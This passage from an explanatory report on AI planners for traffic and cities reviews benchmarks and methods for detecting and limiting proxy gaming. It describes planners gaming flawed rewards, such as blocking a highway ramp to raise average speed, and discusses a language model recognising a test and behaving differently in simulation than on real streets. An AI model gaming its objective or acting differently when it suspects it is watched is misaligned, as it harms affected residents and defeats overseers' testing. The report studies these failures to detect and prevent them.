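| Chicago: GPT-4o's choice in all 10 rounds | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago: Claude's choice in 6 of 10 rounds | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Houston: best on both measures | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1 |
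| Houston: GPT-4o's choice in all 10 rounds | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1 |

In the other four Chicago rounds, Claude made the same choice as GPT-4o. The winner was also the same under two other voting rules, in which GPT-4o approved several policies without ranking them.

GPT-4o's choice for Chicago ranks second of the 27 policies on total utility. It would achieve about 91% of the possible improvement over the current policy, and about 71% of the possible improvement for the worst-off traveller. But this test is easy to do well on, because any of the 18 policies with a driver fee would beat the current policy on total utility.

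The models consistently favored taxes below the benchmark recommendation. One possible reason is the prompt, which included several reminders that taxes and fees would leave residents with less money. It gave the example of a 1% sales tax, which costs $200 a year for someone who spends $20,000.

The lower tax may also be a reasonable choice. Raising the tax in Chicago from 1% to 1.5% would cost that person another $100 a year and shorten each bus trip by about 1.4 minutes. Someone who makes 500 bus trips a year would save about 12 hours, for roughly $8.50 an hour. Some residents would gladly pay that and others couldn't afford it. The benchmark is also a welfare proxy that rests on assumptions, so a vote that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

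Yan and colleagues didn't compare the simulated votes with real ones, which would be a better standard. Some of the voting patterns were plausible. For example, representatives of poorer communities tended to resist higher taxes, and GPT-4o favoured higher driver fees in communities where many households had no car. But simulating separate communities made little difference to the result. When GPT-4o represented an average Chicago resident instead, the same policy won eight of ten rounds, and a version with a $1 driver fee won the other two.

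The choice of language model mattered more. When the researchers added local statistics to the prompts, GPT-4o always chose a 1% tax and Claude always chose 0.5%. A planner that maximized support in such a referendum could therefore set the tax twice as high if the voters were simulated with GPT-4o instead of Claude.

### Exam questions for planners

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models on professional planning knowledge. They wrote 405 scenarios, in American and Chinese versions, based on university courses and on materials from both countries' professional exams. The scenarios cover planning theory, related disciplines, regulation and practice, at five levels of difficulty:

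| Level | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Choose the correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Choose all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Judge whether a claim is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models handle analysis well but lack conceptual understanding and practical wisdom. The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because each level uses a different type of question. Guessing whether a claim is valid works about half the time, but rarely works when the task is to select every correct statement. The "Evaluate" questions also don't require much evaluation. In one, the test-taker only has to name the theory that describes a city with several loosely connected centres, the multiple nuclei model.

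Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score, about 84%, and a very small Qwen model had the worst, 39%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91% on the American version and 47% on the Chinese one. Deng and colleagues attribute this gap to training mainly on English text, but a technical fault seems more likely, because Gemini scored only 41% on the easiest Chinese questions, while the small Qwen model scored 65%.

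A language model did much of the marking. The researchers tried several prompts for it and chose one whose scores correlated at 0.67 with those of human experts on 60 scenarios. The benchmark also compares answers with experts' keys and ratings, not with working planners' scores on the same test. Most of the models tested were small ones that anyone can download, and the researchers expect the leading commercial models to do better.

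Some of the errors they describe would matter in a planning office. Models invented regulations by mixing rules from different places. When asked whether to allow a zoning exception that would add affordable housing but change a neighbourhood's character, the models typically listed the considerations without recommending a decision. An AI planner that maximizes a score has the opposite fault of always producing a decision, even when the score leaves out the values in dispute.

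### Emergence World

In 2026 the AI lab Emergence AI let several models run simulated towns with no single score to maximize. Riethmüller described the results in *Research simulation*, an article on the German technology site heise. Over 15 days, the ten AI agents in each town could manage resources, put up public buildings and vote on laws.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No crimes, and the agents approved nearly every proposed law |
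| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 crimes |
| GPT-5 Mini | Few crimes and two laws, but all the agents soon died because they neglected to eat and drink |
| Grok 4.1 | Many laws, which the agents ignored, and collapse after four days |

When agents from all four models shared a town, they committed more than 350 crimes and only three survived.

With one town for each of four models, the sample is far too small to rank the models' fitness to govern. If every town had a 50% chance of collapse whichever model ran it, the observed result of two collapses and two survivals would still be the most likely one, with a probability of 6 in 16. The ten agents in a town aren't independent cases, because they run on the same model and affect one another. Some of the models were also smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' products, so the results don't compare the companies' best models.

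The open-ended goal makes the results hard to interpret and leaves the agents no proxy to game. Starvation is clearly a failure and looks like incompetence, since it serves no obvious purpose. But near-unanimous votes could mean that the laws were good or that ten copies of one model tend to agree. Without a stated goal, an observer can't tell whether the agents in a town with many crimes failed at their task or pursued a different one.

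Emergence AI also benefits from publicity, and a town that starves or descends into crime attracts far more of it than four towns with similar outcomes would. A fairer comparison would need many towns per model and a definition of success fixed in advance.

### When the planner can read its task

None of these results is a clear case of a language model gaming a traffic or city score. In the signal tests, drivers' travel times improved even though LLMLight's critic had learned only to shorten queues. But the researchers designed these tests to compare performance, and the tests' measures count only vehicles. The controllers also had no separate pedestrian phase, so the tests could have missed a failure like the one in Manchester.

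Unlike the planner at the highway merge, which received only numbers, a language model may be able to infer what a proxy is for. If told to maximize average speed, it might infer that the designer wants people to arrive sooner, and therefore let cars leave the ramp. It might also find that blocking the ramp satisfies the instruction as written.

A tester could distinguish misunderstanding from gaming by running the same task with and without a sentence that explains the purpose. If the planner stops blocking the ramp when told that everyone's journey matters, the original instruction was probably unclear. If it keeps blocking the ramp but can correctly state the purpose when asked, it probably didn't misunderstand.

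A language model may also recognize that it is being tested. The Jinan and Hangzhou recordings are public and appear in many papers, which may be in a model's training data. The Chicago prompt attributed its travel times to the region's real planning agency, although they came from the researchers' own model, and it offered 27 suspiciously tidy combinations of taxes and fees. A model with detailed knowledge of Chicago could easily conclude that the referendum in the prompt was fictional.

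Test results could be misleading in either direction if a planner infers that it is probably being tested in a simulation. It might take more care of pedestrians than it would on a real street, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it might raise its score at the expense of simulated pedestrians on the grounds that they can't suffer, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

To check for this, a tester can keep the traffic and instructions the same and change only the clues about whether the traffic is simulated. One description might mention CityFlow and a one-hour run, while another gives street names and a time of day. If pedestrians wait 25 seconds on average under one description and 90 under the other, the planner is responding to the clues, and neither figure reliably predicts its behaviour on a real street. Searching the planner's written reasoning for words like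 "simulation" can also help, but a model may respond to a clue without mentioning it.

The risk depends on how much information the planner can access. A signal controller that receives the same lane counts in the same format from a simulator and from a street has little evidence to tell the two apart. CityPlanner has much better evidence because it can open the program that scores its plans.

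## Detecting and limiting proxy gaming

A tester can search a language model's written reasoning for signs of gaming, but the planner at the highway merge only turns numbers into accelerations and produces no written reasoning. The target measure may also be unavailable, since door-to-door journey times are hard to measure in a real city. The tester then has to detect gaming from the planner's behaviour, or train the planner in a way that makes gaming less likely.

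### Comparing a planner with a trusted one

In 2022, Pan and colleagues introduced Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting proxy gaming. The tester starts with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The tester must then identify which of several other planners are problematic without seeing their scores on the target measure. For the merge with average speed as the proxy, the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units, because small planners merged normally.

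The detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown planner five times, for 270 steps each.
2. Every ten steps, record how likely it is to choose each possible acceleration, and how likely the trusted policy would be to choose each one in the same situation.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one anomaly score, using either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

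Pan and colleagues used two measures of distance. If p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action, and m is the average of p and q, the formulas are:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ × sum of p log(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log(q/m)

Hellinger = ½ × sum of (√p − √q)²

Suppose a policy can only accelerate or brake. The trusted policy accelerates with 90% probability, and the unknown planner brakes with 90% probability. The Hellinger distance between them is then 0.4, and the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.53 with base-2 logarithms. Both distances are 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

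The benchmark's metric for detectors is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic planner a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Proxy | Problematic planners | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
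| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. With average speed as the proxy, the 7 problematic planners and 16 acceptable ones form 112 pairs. The three detectors ranked 59, 62 and 80 of these pairs correctly, while guessing would get 56 right on average. Even the best result is weak evidence, because random scores would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

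A detector that uses a planner's average difference from a trusted policy can disagree with one that uses the range of those differences, because the two measures respond to different behaviour. Suppose a tester checks two planners 27 times each. The first differs from the trusted policy by 0.2 at every check, so its average is 0.2 and its range is 0. The second matches the trusted policy at 24 checks and differs by 0.9 at the other three, so its average is only 0.1 but its range is 0.9. The second planner may have stopped a car at the three moments when it should have merged, yet the first looks more suspicious on the average. A tester who doesn't know what form the gaming will take has no good way to choose between the two detectors.

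The labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled each planner by comparing its target score with those of the other planners, so a "problematic" planner may just be worse than the others. The benchmark also left out the ambiguous cases, which probably made the task easier.

A detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Pan and colleagues report each detector's F-1 score at its best threshold. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic planners caught. For the merge with wrong weights, all three detectors scored 0.824. A detector that flagged every planner would get the same score, because seven of the ten planners were problematic.

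A more basic problem is that these distances measure how unfamiliar a planner's behavior is, not how harmful it is. A planner that merges more smoothly than the trusted policy would also score as different from it. Low distances aren't fully reassuring either, especially if the detector is used in training. Pan and colleagues warn that the planner would then be optimizing against the detector, which would have to be robust to that optimization. A tester who wants an independent warning should keep the detector out of training, as with the target measure.

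### Keeping the planner close to a base policy

The most direct way to limit gaming is to forbid specific behaviors. For example, a rule that no car may wait on the ramp for more than a minute would prevent the known failure at the merge. But designers have to anticipate a failure before they can write a rule against it, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that this approach only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

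Their own method requires less foresight. It keeps the planner close to a base policy, such as a model of human driving, on the grounds that the proxy is most trustworthy in the situations its designer had in mind. Their definition of gaming requires the proxy to correlate positively with the target under the base policy, and the method uses the size of this correlation, r:

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ(proxy)] × [(target − mean target) / σ(target)]

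Here σ is the standard deviation. The definition does not cover situations that the base policy never reaches, where the proxy can be completely wrong.

The method also needs a measure of how far a trained planner has moved from the base policy. A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it visits each combination of situation and action over a run. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) compares two occupancy measures:

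χ² = average of (frequency under the trained planner / frequency under the base policy) − 1

The average is over the trained planner's behavior. Suppose all that matters is whether a car is stopped on the ramp, which happens 1% of the time under the base policy. If the trained planner raises this to 11%, χ² is about 1. At 21% it is about 4, and at 50% it is about 24.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the target improves, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

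target gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. Since √(1 − 0.64) is 0.6, the results are:

- If χ² is 1, the target gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.
- If χ² is 4, the limit is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the target may have got worse.

The same rise in the proxy is therefore encouraging when the planner still drives much like people do, but it doesn't guarantee that the target improved when the planner's driving is less like theirs. The target could still have improved despite the negative figure, so that figure isn't a forecast of harm.

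This suggests training the planner on the proxy minus a penalty for distance:

proxy score − λ√χ², where λ = σ(proxy) × √(1 − r²)

With a perfect correlation, the penalty disappears. With a correlation of 0.8, λ is 0.6 standard deviations, and with 0.3 it is about 0.95.

A continuous highway has too many situations to count, so a second neural network, the discriminator, estimates the frequencies. It receives samples of driving from both policies and learns to identify which policy produced each sample. The planner loses reward for driving that the discriminator can easily attribute to it, and the two networks take turns training.

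### Why small changes in behaviour can add up

Developers of chatbots already use a similar penalty, but theirs, like the Polynomaly detectors, usually compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. Small differences in actions can lead to very different situations. Suppose a car is standing at the end of a ramp. At each step, it has a 20% chance of setting off under the base policy and a 5% chance under the trained planner. The Hellinger distance between these choices is only 0.03, but the average wait rises from 5 steps to 20. A penalty on the occupancy measure would count the extra time standing still.

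The chi-squared divergence penalizes behaviour that was very rare before training much more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which chatbot developers generally use. KL grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as common as under the base policy, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 7.

### How well the penalties work

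Laidlaw and colleagues compared six penalties in simulators for traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. They also trained a chatbot, for which penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. These are the median target scores over five training runs, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
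|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on situations, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
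| Penalty on situations, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Trained on the target | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In traffic, all six penalties turned a disaster into an improvement on human-like driving. The best one recovered most of the gain that training on the target would have brought:

(2.28 − 1.15) / (2.28 − 0.93) = 84%

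In the epidemic, the best penalty recovered only 21%:

(12.26 − 10.24) / (12.26 − 2.65) = 21%

With penalties on actions, the epidemic result was almost the same as the base policy's. So a penalty can prevent most of the damage from a flawed proxy but also prevent most of the possible benefit.

The KL penalty on situations was the best penalty for the epidemic but the least reliable one for traffic, where it had a respectable median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6. Four runs close to the median and a fifth at about −58, as bad as a planner with no penalty, would produce about that much spread. One of the five planners therefore probably blocked the ramp, which the median doesn't show.

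In the traffic simulation, the chi-squared penalty applied only to situations, not actions, did little better than the base policy. The theory covers this penalty only when the reward doesn't depend on actions, but the traffic reward depends on acceleration, which is an action.

These results are also more favourable than a city should expect, because the researchers tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best target score. A tester who can't see the target can't do this. The formula for λ reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because calculating r also requires the target. However, r depends only on the base policy's behaviour, so a city could estimate it by surveying the journeys people make now, before a planner takes control.

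### Preparing for the worst plausible target

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a more pessimistic method. An imaginary opponent picks the target on which the planner scores worst, out of all targets that have a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. The method is called *max-min* because the planner learns to maximize the score that the opponent minimizes. A formula gives the opponent's best choice directly, so there is no need to train a second planner to play the opponent.

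With gains again in standard deviations, the worst case is:

target gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this formula guarantees a target gain of 0.8 when χ² is 1, compared with 0.5 under the earlier bound. When χ² is 4, the result is −0.24, almost the same as under the earlier bound. The improvement comes from subtracting the squared proxy gain, which removes the penalty for the minimum change in behaviour a planner needs to raise the proxy.

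Liu and colleagues also tested a linear version, which assumes that the target is a weighted sum of known terms, such as speed, smoothness and spacing. The opponent can then change only the weights. These are their results for the highway merge, on a scale where the base policy always scores 0:

| Planner | Actual target | Worst case | Worst case, weights on the proxy's terms | Worst case, weights on the target's terms |
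|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy penalty | 16.91 | about −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Occupancy penalty, better-trained discriminator | 10.26 | about −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Max-min | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Linear max-min | 16.46 | about −11,900 | +0.20 | −0.12 |

The original occupancy penalty did best on the actual target. The max-min planner scored about a quarter lower, but its worst case was far milder. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the designer knows about the target.

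The max-min planner's worst case is still far below 0, the base policy's score by definition. A designer who cared only about this worst case would do better to keep the human-like base policy. The worst-case column also excludes situations that the base policy never visits, where the opponent could make the reward arbitrarily low.

Linear max-min achieved a positive guarantee when the opponent could only reweight the proxy's own terms, but not when the list of terms included commute time instead of average speed. Because reweighting existing terms can't reveal a missing one, the first guarantee was falsely reassuring about the proxy's most important error, which was using average speed instead of commute time.

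The study also found a weakness in how Laidlaw and colleagues had estimated occupancy. In traffic, their discriminator's error stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, which is what a network gets if it can't tell the two policies apart. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for longer, which brought the error below 0.2 but raised the total training time from about five hours to ten. With the better discriminator, the planner with the occupancy penalty visited fewer situations that the base policy had not visited, but it also scored lower on the actual target.

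In the epidemic simulator, the max-min methods did better on the actual target too. Max-min scored 1.25 and its linear version 3.65, while the occupancy penalty scored −1.04, slightly worse than the base policy. The original study reported an improvement with that penalty, so its benefit may depend on training details.

Liu and colleagues chose the assumed correlation without using the target, which is a practical advantage. They trained planners with different assumed correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case score. For traffic, that correlation was 0.3. The guarantee still depends on the real target having that correlation with the proxy. If the true correlation were 0.1, the max-min planner's worst case would fall from −268 to about −2,800.

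### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

The methods so far leave the flawed proxy as it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead use people's judgements to correct it, in a method from October 2025 called Preference-Based Reward Repair:

1. Train a planner on the current reward.
2. Record some of its runs, and some runs by a base policy.
3. Ask people which run in each pair is better.
4. Train a neural network to add a correction to the reward so that it agrees with their answers, then repeat.

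The method assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher true total, but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the runs are close:

probability of preferring run A to run B = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

Suppose the proxy reward gives 24.5 points to a run in which cars merge and 27.3 to one in which they block the ramp. The formula then predicts that people will prefer the merging run only 6% of the time. If they nearly always prefer it, the reward must be wrong. Lowering the blocked run's score by 5 points raises the prediction to 90%.

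Raising the score of the merging run by 5 points would fit the answers equally well, but the method favours lowering the score of the worse run. Otherwise the planner might learn to copy everything the base policy does, including its mistakes. The method also favours leaving the reward unchanged for pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both preferences weaken as the method collects more comparisons.

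In traffic, each round used 19 runs by the planner and 19 by the base policy, which gives 361 pairs. The repaired reward produced planners that beat the base policy, and after the first round no rival method did significantly better. But traffic was the only one of four settings where the method never significantly beat all its rivals. After two rounds it performed about as well as a standard method that ignores the proxy and learns the whole reward from comparisons. Starting from average speed therefore seems to have saved little effort at the merge, although the results were more stable.

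The repaired reward also held up when the researchers trained planners on it for longer in the traffic and epidemic simulations, but in the insulin simulation, longer training eventually made the results worse. A repaired reward is still a proxy, and a planner may find flaws in it that the comparisons didn't cover.

In these tests, a program, not people, compared the runs using the target measure and added some random errors. Human judges would have to notice a stranded car in a recording of dozens of vehicles, and if the recording showed only the highway, they might prefer the run with the blocked ramp. They may also disagree for good reasons. A driver and a pedestrian could rank two signal plans in opposite orders, and the method doesn't settle whose ranking should count.

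Comparisons with a base policy can also stop correcting the proxy before the planner finds a better plan. Suppose people wait 60 seconds under the current signal plan, 50 under the planner's plan, and only 35 under a third plan that the proxy scores too low. Judges and the proxy both rank the planner's plan above the current one, so the comparison doesn't reveal the proxy's error, and the planner may never try the third plan. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a simple case like this and propose extra exploration to address it, but they left the exploration out of their experiments because it was impractical in complicated simulators.

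### Good plans that look unfamiliar

A penalty for leaving the base policy applies to unfamiliar behaviour whether it helps or harms residents. In a network with Braess's paradox, closing a road could shorten everyone's journey, but the bounds don't cover that plan if the base policy never closes roads. If the base policy closes the road 1% of the time and the planner does so half the time, the χ² divergence is about 24. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by about three standard deviations before Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guaranteed any improvement.

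Weakening the penalty allows more of these plans but also makes gaming easier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that when the base policy is poor, there may be no penalty strength that works well. A strong penalty keeps the planner close to the poor policy, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Staying close to the base policy can also preserve existing harms. If a city's signals already make pedestrians wait too long, a planner that stays close to their current timing will probably do the same.

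A city could widen the base policy gradually. It might close a road for a month, measure journeys across the area, and add the results to the data that define familiar behaviour. The planner could then use closures without a large penalty, and the city would have checked the proxy against the target in those conditions. This is slower than letting the planner search freely, and it works only for changes that are safe to try and easy to reverse.

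### An audit list

None of these methods is reliable enough to replace a direct look at the results. Before relying on a planner, a tester should:

- Report results by group. For traffic, this means separate figures for each approach to a junction and for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians. For land use, it means separate figures by income and district, including residents who moved away. The longest waits belong in the report as well as the averages.
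- Count the unfinished trips, including vehicles that never managed to enter the map.
- Replay some runs and watch them. The most useful ones are those with the highest proxy scores, those that differ most from the trusted policy, and a few chosen at random. At the merge, a short replay would show the cars standing on the ramp.
- Train planners of several sizes, including one larger than the city intends to use, and plot the proxy and the target for each, since gaming can appear suddenly. If only the largest planner games the proxy, the current one may be safe, but the city should repeat the test before any upgrade.
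- Change the simulator's settings without retraining the planner. The tester can lengthen the runs, vary the traffic, make drivers more cautious, stop the program from removing jammed cars, or switch to another simulator. If a small change wipes out the planner's advantage, the advantage probably came from a quirk of the simulation.

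## Judging what a simulated city shows about AI that governs people

A planner that passes all of these checks has still only governed simulated people. When the tester wants to draw conclusions about an AI system with power over real people, a simulated city can support some claims much better than others.

### The case for simulated cities

A city planner's decision affects thousands of people whose interests conflict, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person at a time. Giving one street a green light makes traffic on the cross street wait, so a planner has many chances to raise a total at someone's expense. Pan and colleagues chose their settings, including traffic and epidemic control, because each requires balancing several goals. A simulator can also compute the target measure at every step, which is rarely possible in real traffic or epidemics.

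Failures in a simulator use computing time but harm no real people, so researchers can safely produce the failures they need to study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted in 2026 that methods that learn from people's comparisons need plenty of bad behaviour to compare, and that collecting it in the real world can be unsafe.

A tester can also restart the same simulated outbreak from the same random seed and change only the policy, whereas a government faces each epidemic once. The tester can vary the planner's abilities too, including how much it knows. When Pan and colleagues raised the rate of testing for infection in a simulated epidemic, the planner had better information about infections, but its proxy score stayed about the same and its target score fell slightly.

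Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious version of this case. *CERN for AI*, named after the European particle physics laboratory, proposes a virtual city whose "digital citizens" are language models with different personalities. Each could see its surroundings, move about freely and choose its own activities. Developers would watch for undesired behaviour, correct it and test the effects of AI on services such as health care before introducing it in the real world. AI systems that had proved trustworthy would teach and supervise the ones under test.

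The proposal is purely theoretical, and Bojić and colleagues acknowledge that a virtual city can't cover everything that happens in a real one. It also leaves open the most important question, which is how to decide which AI systems are trustworthy enough to be teachers. If they qualify by behaving well in the virtual city, the test is circular. The proposal would also use reinforcement learning to reward desired actions, so someone would have to write a reward, with the usual risks of a flawed proxy. Simulated cities populated by language models, like the Berlin model, also lose some of the advantage of repeatable runs.

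### Objections and replies

Researchers deliberately set up the best-known failures. A defender of these tests can reply that car makers also crash cars on purpose, and that testing a detector requires known failures. Flawed proxies also didn't always cause failures, since four of the nine that Pan and colleagues wrote did not worsen the target measure. A few failures were not set up, such as the case where Manchester pedestrians hardly ever got to cross, but there are too few to show how common such failures are.

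A harder objection is that the target measure is itself only a formula, and the choice of formula can be arbitrary. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues treated health as the proxy and cost as the target, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. A planner that raised costs to improve health would fail in the first study and succeed in the second. The best reply is that some outcomes, such as a car never leaving the ramp, are harmful under any sensible target. Where the verdict does depend on the formula, the tester should report results under several targets.

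Simulated people can't protest, vote, sue or move away unless someone programs them to. The drivers on the blocked ramp wait forever, while real drivers would soon call the highway authority. Leaving out these responses can make a planner look worse or better than it would be in a real city. Public pressure might stop a harmful planner early, so the simulation would exaggerate the damage, but it might also defeat a plan that works only if everyone complies. Researchers have added some of these responses, such as votes on land use and households that move when rents rise, but nobody seems to have let simulated residents sue the planner. A simulated protest is also only as realistic as the theory of protest used to program it.

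The network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained for the epidemic simulation had two layers of 128 units, which means fewer than 100,000 adjustable weights, far fewer than even a small language model has. One advantage of small networks is that when a planner that understands nothing blocks a ramp, the reward and training are enough to explain it without supposing any intention. A language model trained on the same reward would have the same incentive, but experiments with small networks can't show what it would do with its better understanding of the task.

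Finally, a planner may score well by exploiting the simulator without learning anything about the policy problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) equates this with reward hacking, because in both cases a planner optimizes an imperfect model, either of the world or of what people want, and exploits its errors. The paper proposes training the model to withstand the planner that will later train on it. That may help with simulators learned from data. For a hand-written simulator like SUMO, the obvious check is to run the planner in a different simulator.

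### An epidemic simulator with a policymaker

The epidemic simulator that Pan and colleagues used in their experiments comes closest to an AI system that governs people, because its planner restricts what a whole population may do. AI researchers and epidemiologists introduced the simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). Its standard town has 1,000 residents, who move each hour between homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital with room for ten critical patients. Each resident has an age, a level of health risk and a set probability of breaking the rules.

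An infectious person k passes on the virus at each contact with probability aₖ. A healthy resident's chance of catching it in a given hour is therefore:

chance of infection = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

At the average spread rate of 0.03, an hour with five infectious contacts gives a 14% chance.

The planner can't see the true number of infections. It gets test results and hospital figures, which run low and lag behind, and each day it raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions. There are five levels, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest). In the original study, the planner tried to keep this daily cost low:

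cost = 0.4 × (critical patients above capacity / capacity) + 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5

The formula also includes a small penalty for changing the stage. The penalty is 0.1 for a day at stage 4 and 0.2 for a day with 15 critical patients and room for ten. Deaths don't appear in the formula, and critical patients count only when there isn't room for them. Kompella and colleagues call their conversion of stages into penalties arbitrary and say that policymakers should substitute real economic costs.

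The trained planner beat the best hand-written rule, which imposed a full lockdown for 30 days and then relaxed it in steps. The planner also did well in a larger town of 10,000, but this tested only scale, because both towns ran on the same program with the same assumptions.

The simulator matched reality only loosely. The researchers tried average spread rates from 0.01 to 0.03 and kept 0.03 because simulated deaths then peaked after about 30 days, as real deaths had in Sweden. That was the highest rate they tried, so a higher one might have fitted better. They call the work a proof of concept and write that anyone using the simulator for real decisions must first calibrate it to the community in question with local experts.

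### Gaming or good policy?

Pan and colleagues gave the planner a proxy that combined infections with the severity of restrictions, while their target measure also included political cost. As the planner's network grew, its behaviour changed suddenly and the target score dropped. The larger planner imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause public unrest.

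The failure is strange because the residents were healthier and, on average, freer. Nobody in the simulation rioted, so the harm exists only as a term in the target formula. Acting before the hospitals fill up also makes sense, since the official figures lag behind the infections. Kompella and colleagues themselves write that the ideal response to a new disease is to stop all non-essential contact at once, and that the window for doing so cheaply is very short.

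The verdict depends on the weight of the political term. Suppose two planners manage the same 120-day outbreak, with costs from the original formula and no charge for changing stage:

| | Early planner | Late planner |
|---|---|---|
| Days at stage 4 | 20 | 50 |
| Days at stage 1 | 100 | 70 |
| Days with 15 critical patients | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | 3.25 | 7.88 |
| Days at stage 4 with few people visibly ill | 20 | 10 |

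The early planner does far better than the late one. The late planner overtakes it only if the formula also includes a political penalty of more than 0.46 for each day at stage 4 when few people are visibly ill. That is more than four times the formula's penalty for the lockdown itself. Some politicians would accept a penalty that large and others would find it absurd, without either side misreading the simulation.

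Other studies make the planner look worse. It clearly games the proxy by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, because it scored far worse on the target than a policy that imitated governments' strategies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported in 2025 that optimizing the proxy produces a planner that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. This is much harder to defend than a short, early lockdown, and it doesn't fit well with the low average restrictions that Pan and colleagues reported. The studies may have trained different planners. But in 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used two rival objectives for the same simulator, and one of them rewards strict, steady restrictions even when infections are low, so behaviour that counted as gaming in their 2025 paper became a legitimate goal.

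The early lockdown in Pan and colleagues' study is therefore better described as a dispute about the target than as gaming, and it is much weaker evidence than the blocked ramp. A better experiment would simulate the politics too. Residents could become more likely to break the rules with every week of restrictions that seem pointless to them. If the early lockdown then collapsed and infections soared, it would have failed on health grounds, regardless of how much weight a political term should get.

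### What a test for government use should include

Public bodies also have to follow fair procedures, which a score for outcomes leaves out. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used research on public administration to derive six criteria that a test of AI agents should meet to be useful to such bodies. They applied the criteria to 1,304 papers on language-model agents. Of these, 640 contained a benchmark and 518 tested agents. Among those, 308 used realistic tasks, 94 of the 308 also linked their tasks into a process, and eight of the 94 concerned public-sector work. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness.

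A language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers. They argue that mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a suitable benchmark because the model generally applied the criteria more loosely than they did. This was true for realism and linked tasks, but the model labeled fewer papers as public-sector than the researchers did (15% against 24%) and may have missed a few. Still, only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness, so even a perfect search would probably have found almost nothing.

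The survey concerned language-model agents, but its criteria are just as useful for city simulators:

| Criterion | A city test that comes close | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that depend on one another | The Beijing planner, which places land uses and then roads | Consultation, appeals and construction |
| Realistic tasks | The Manchester junction, with real sensor data | Effects on neighbouring streets |
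| Public-sector work | The Chicago vote on fares, taxes and driver fees | Real voters |
| A main performance score | Nearly all of them | Agreement on what to score |
| Cost of running the AI | The Berlin model, at $30 to $50 a run | An AI planner to compare with cheaper methods |
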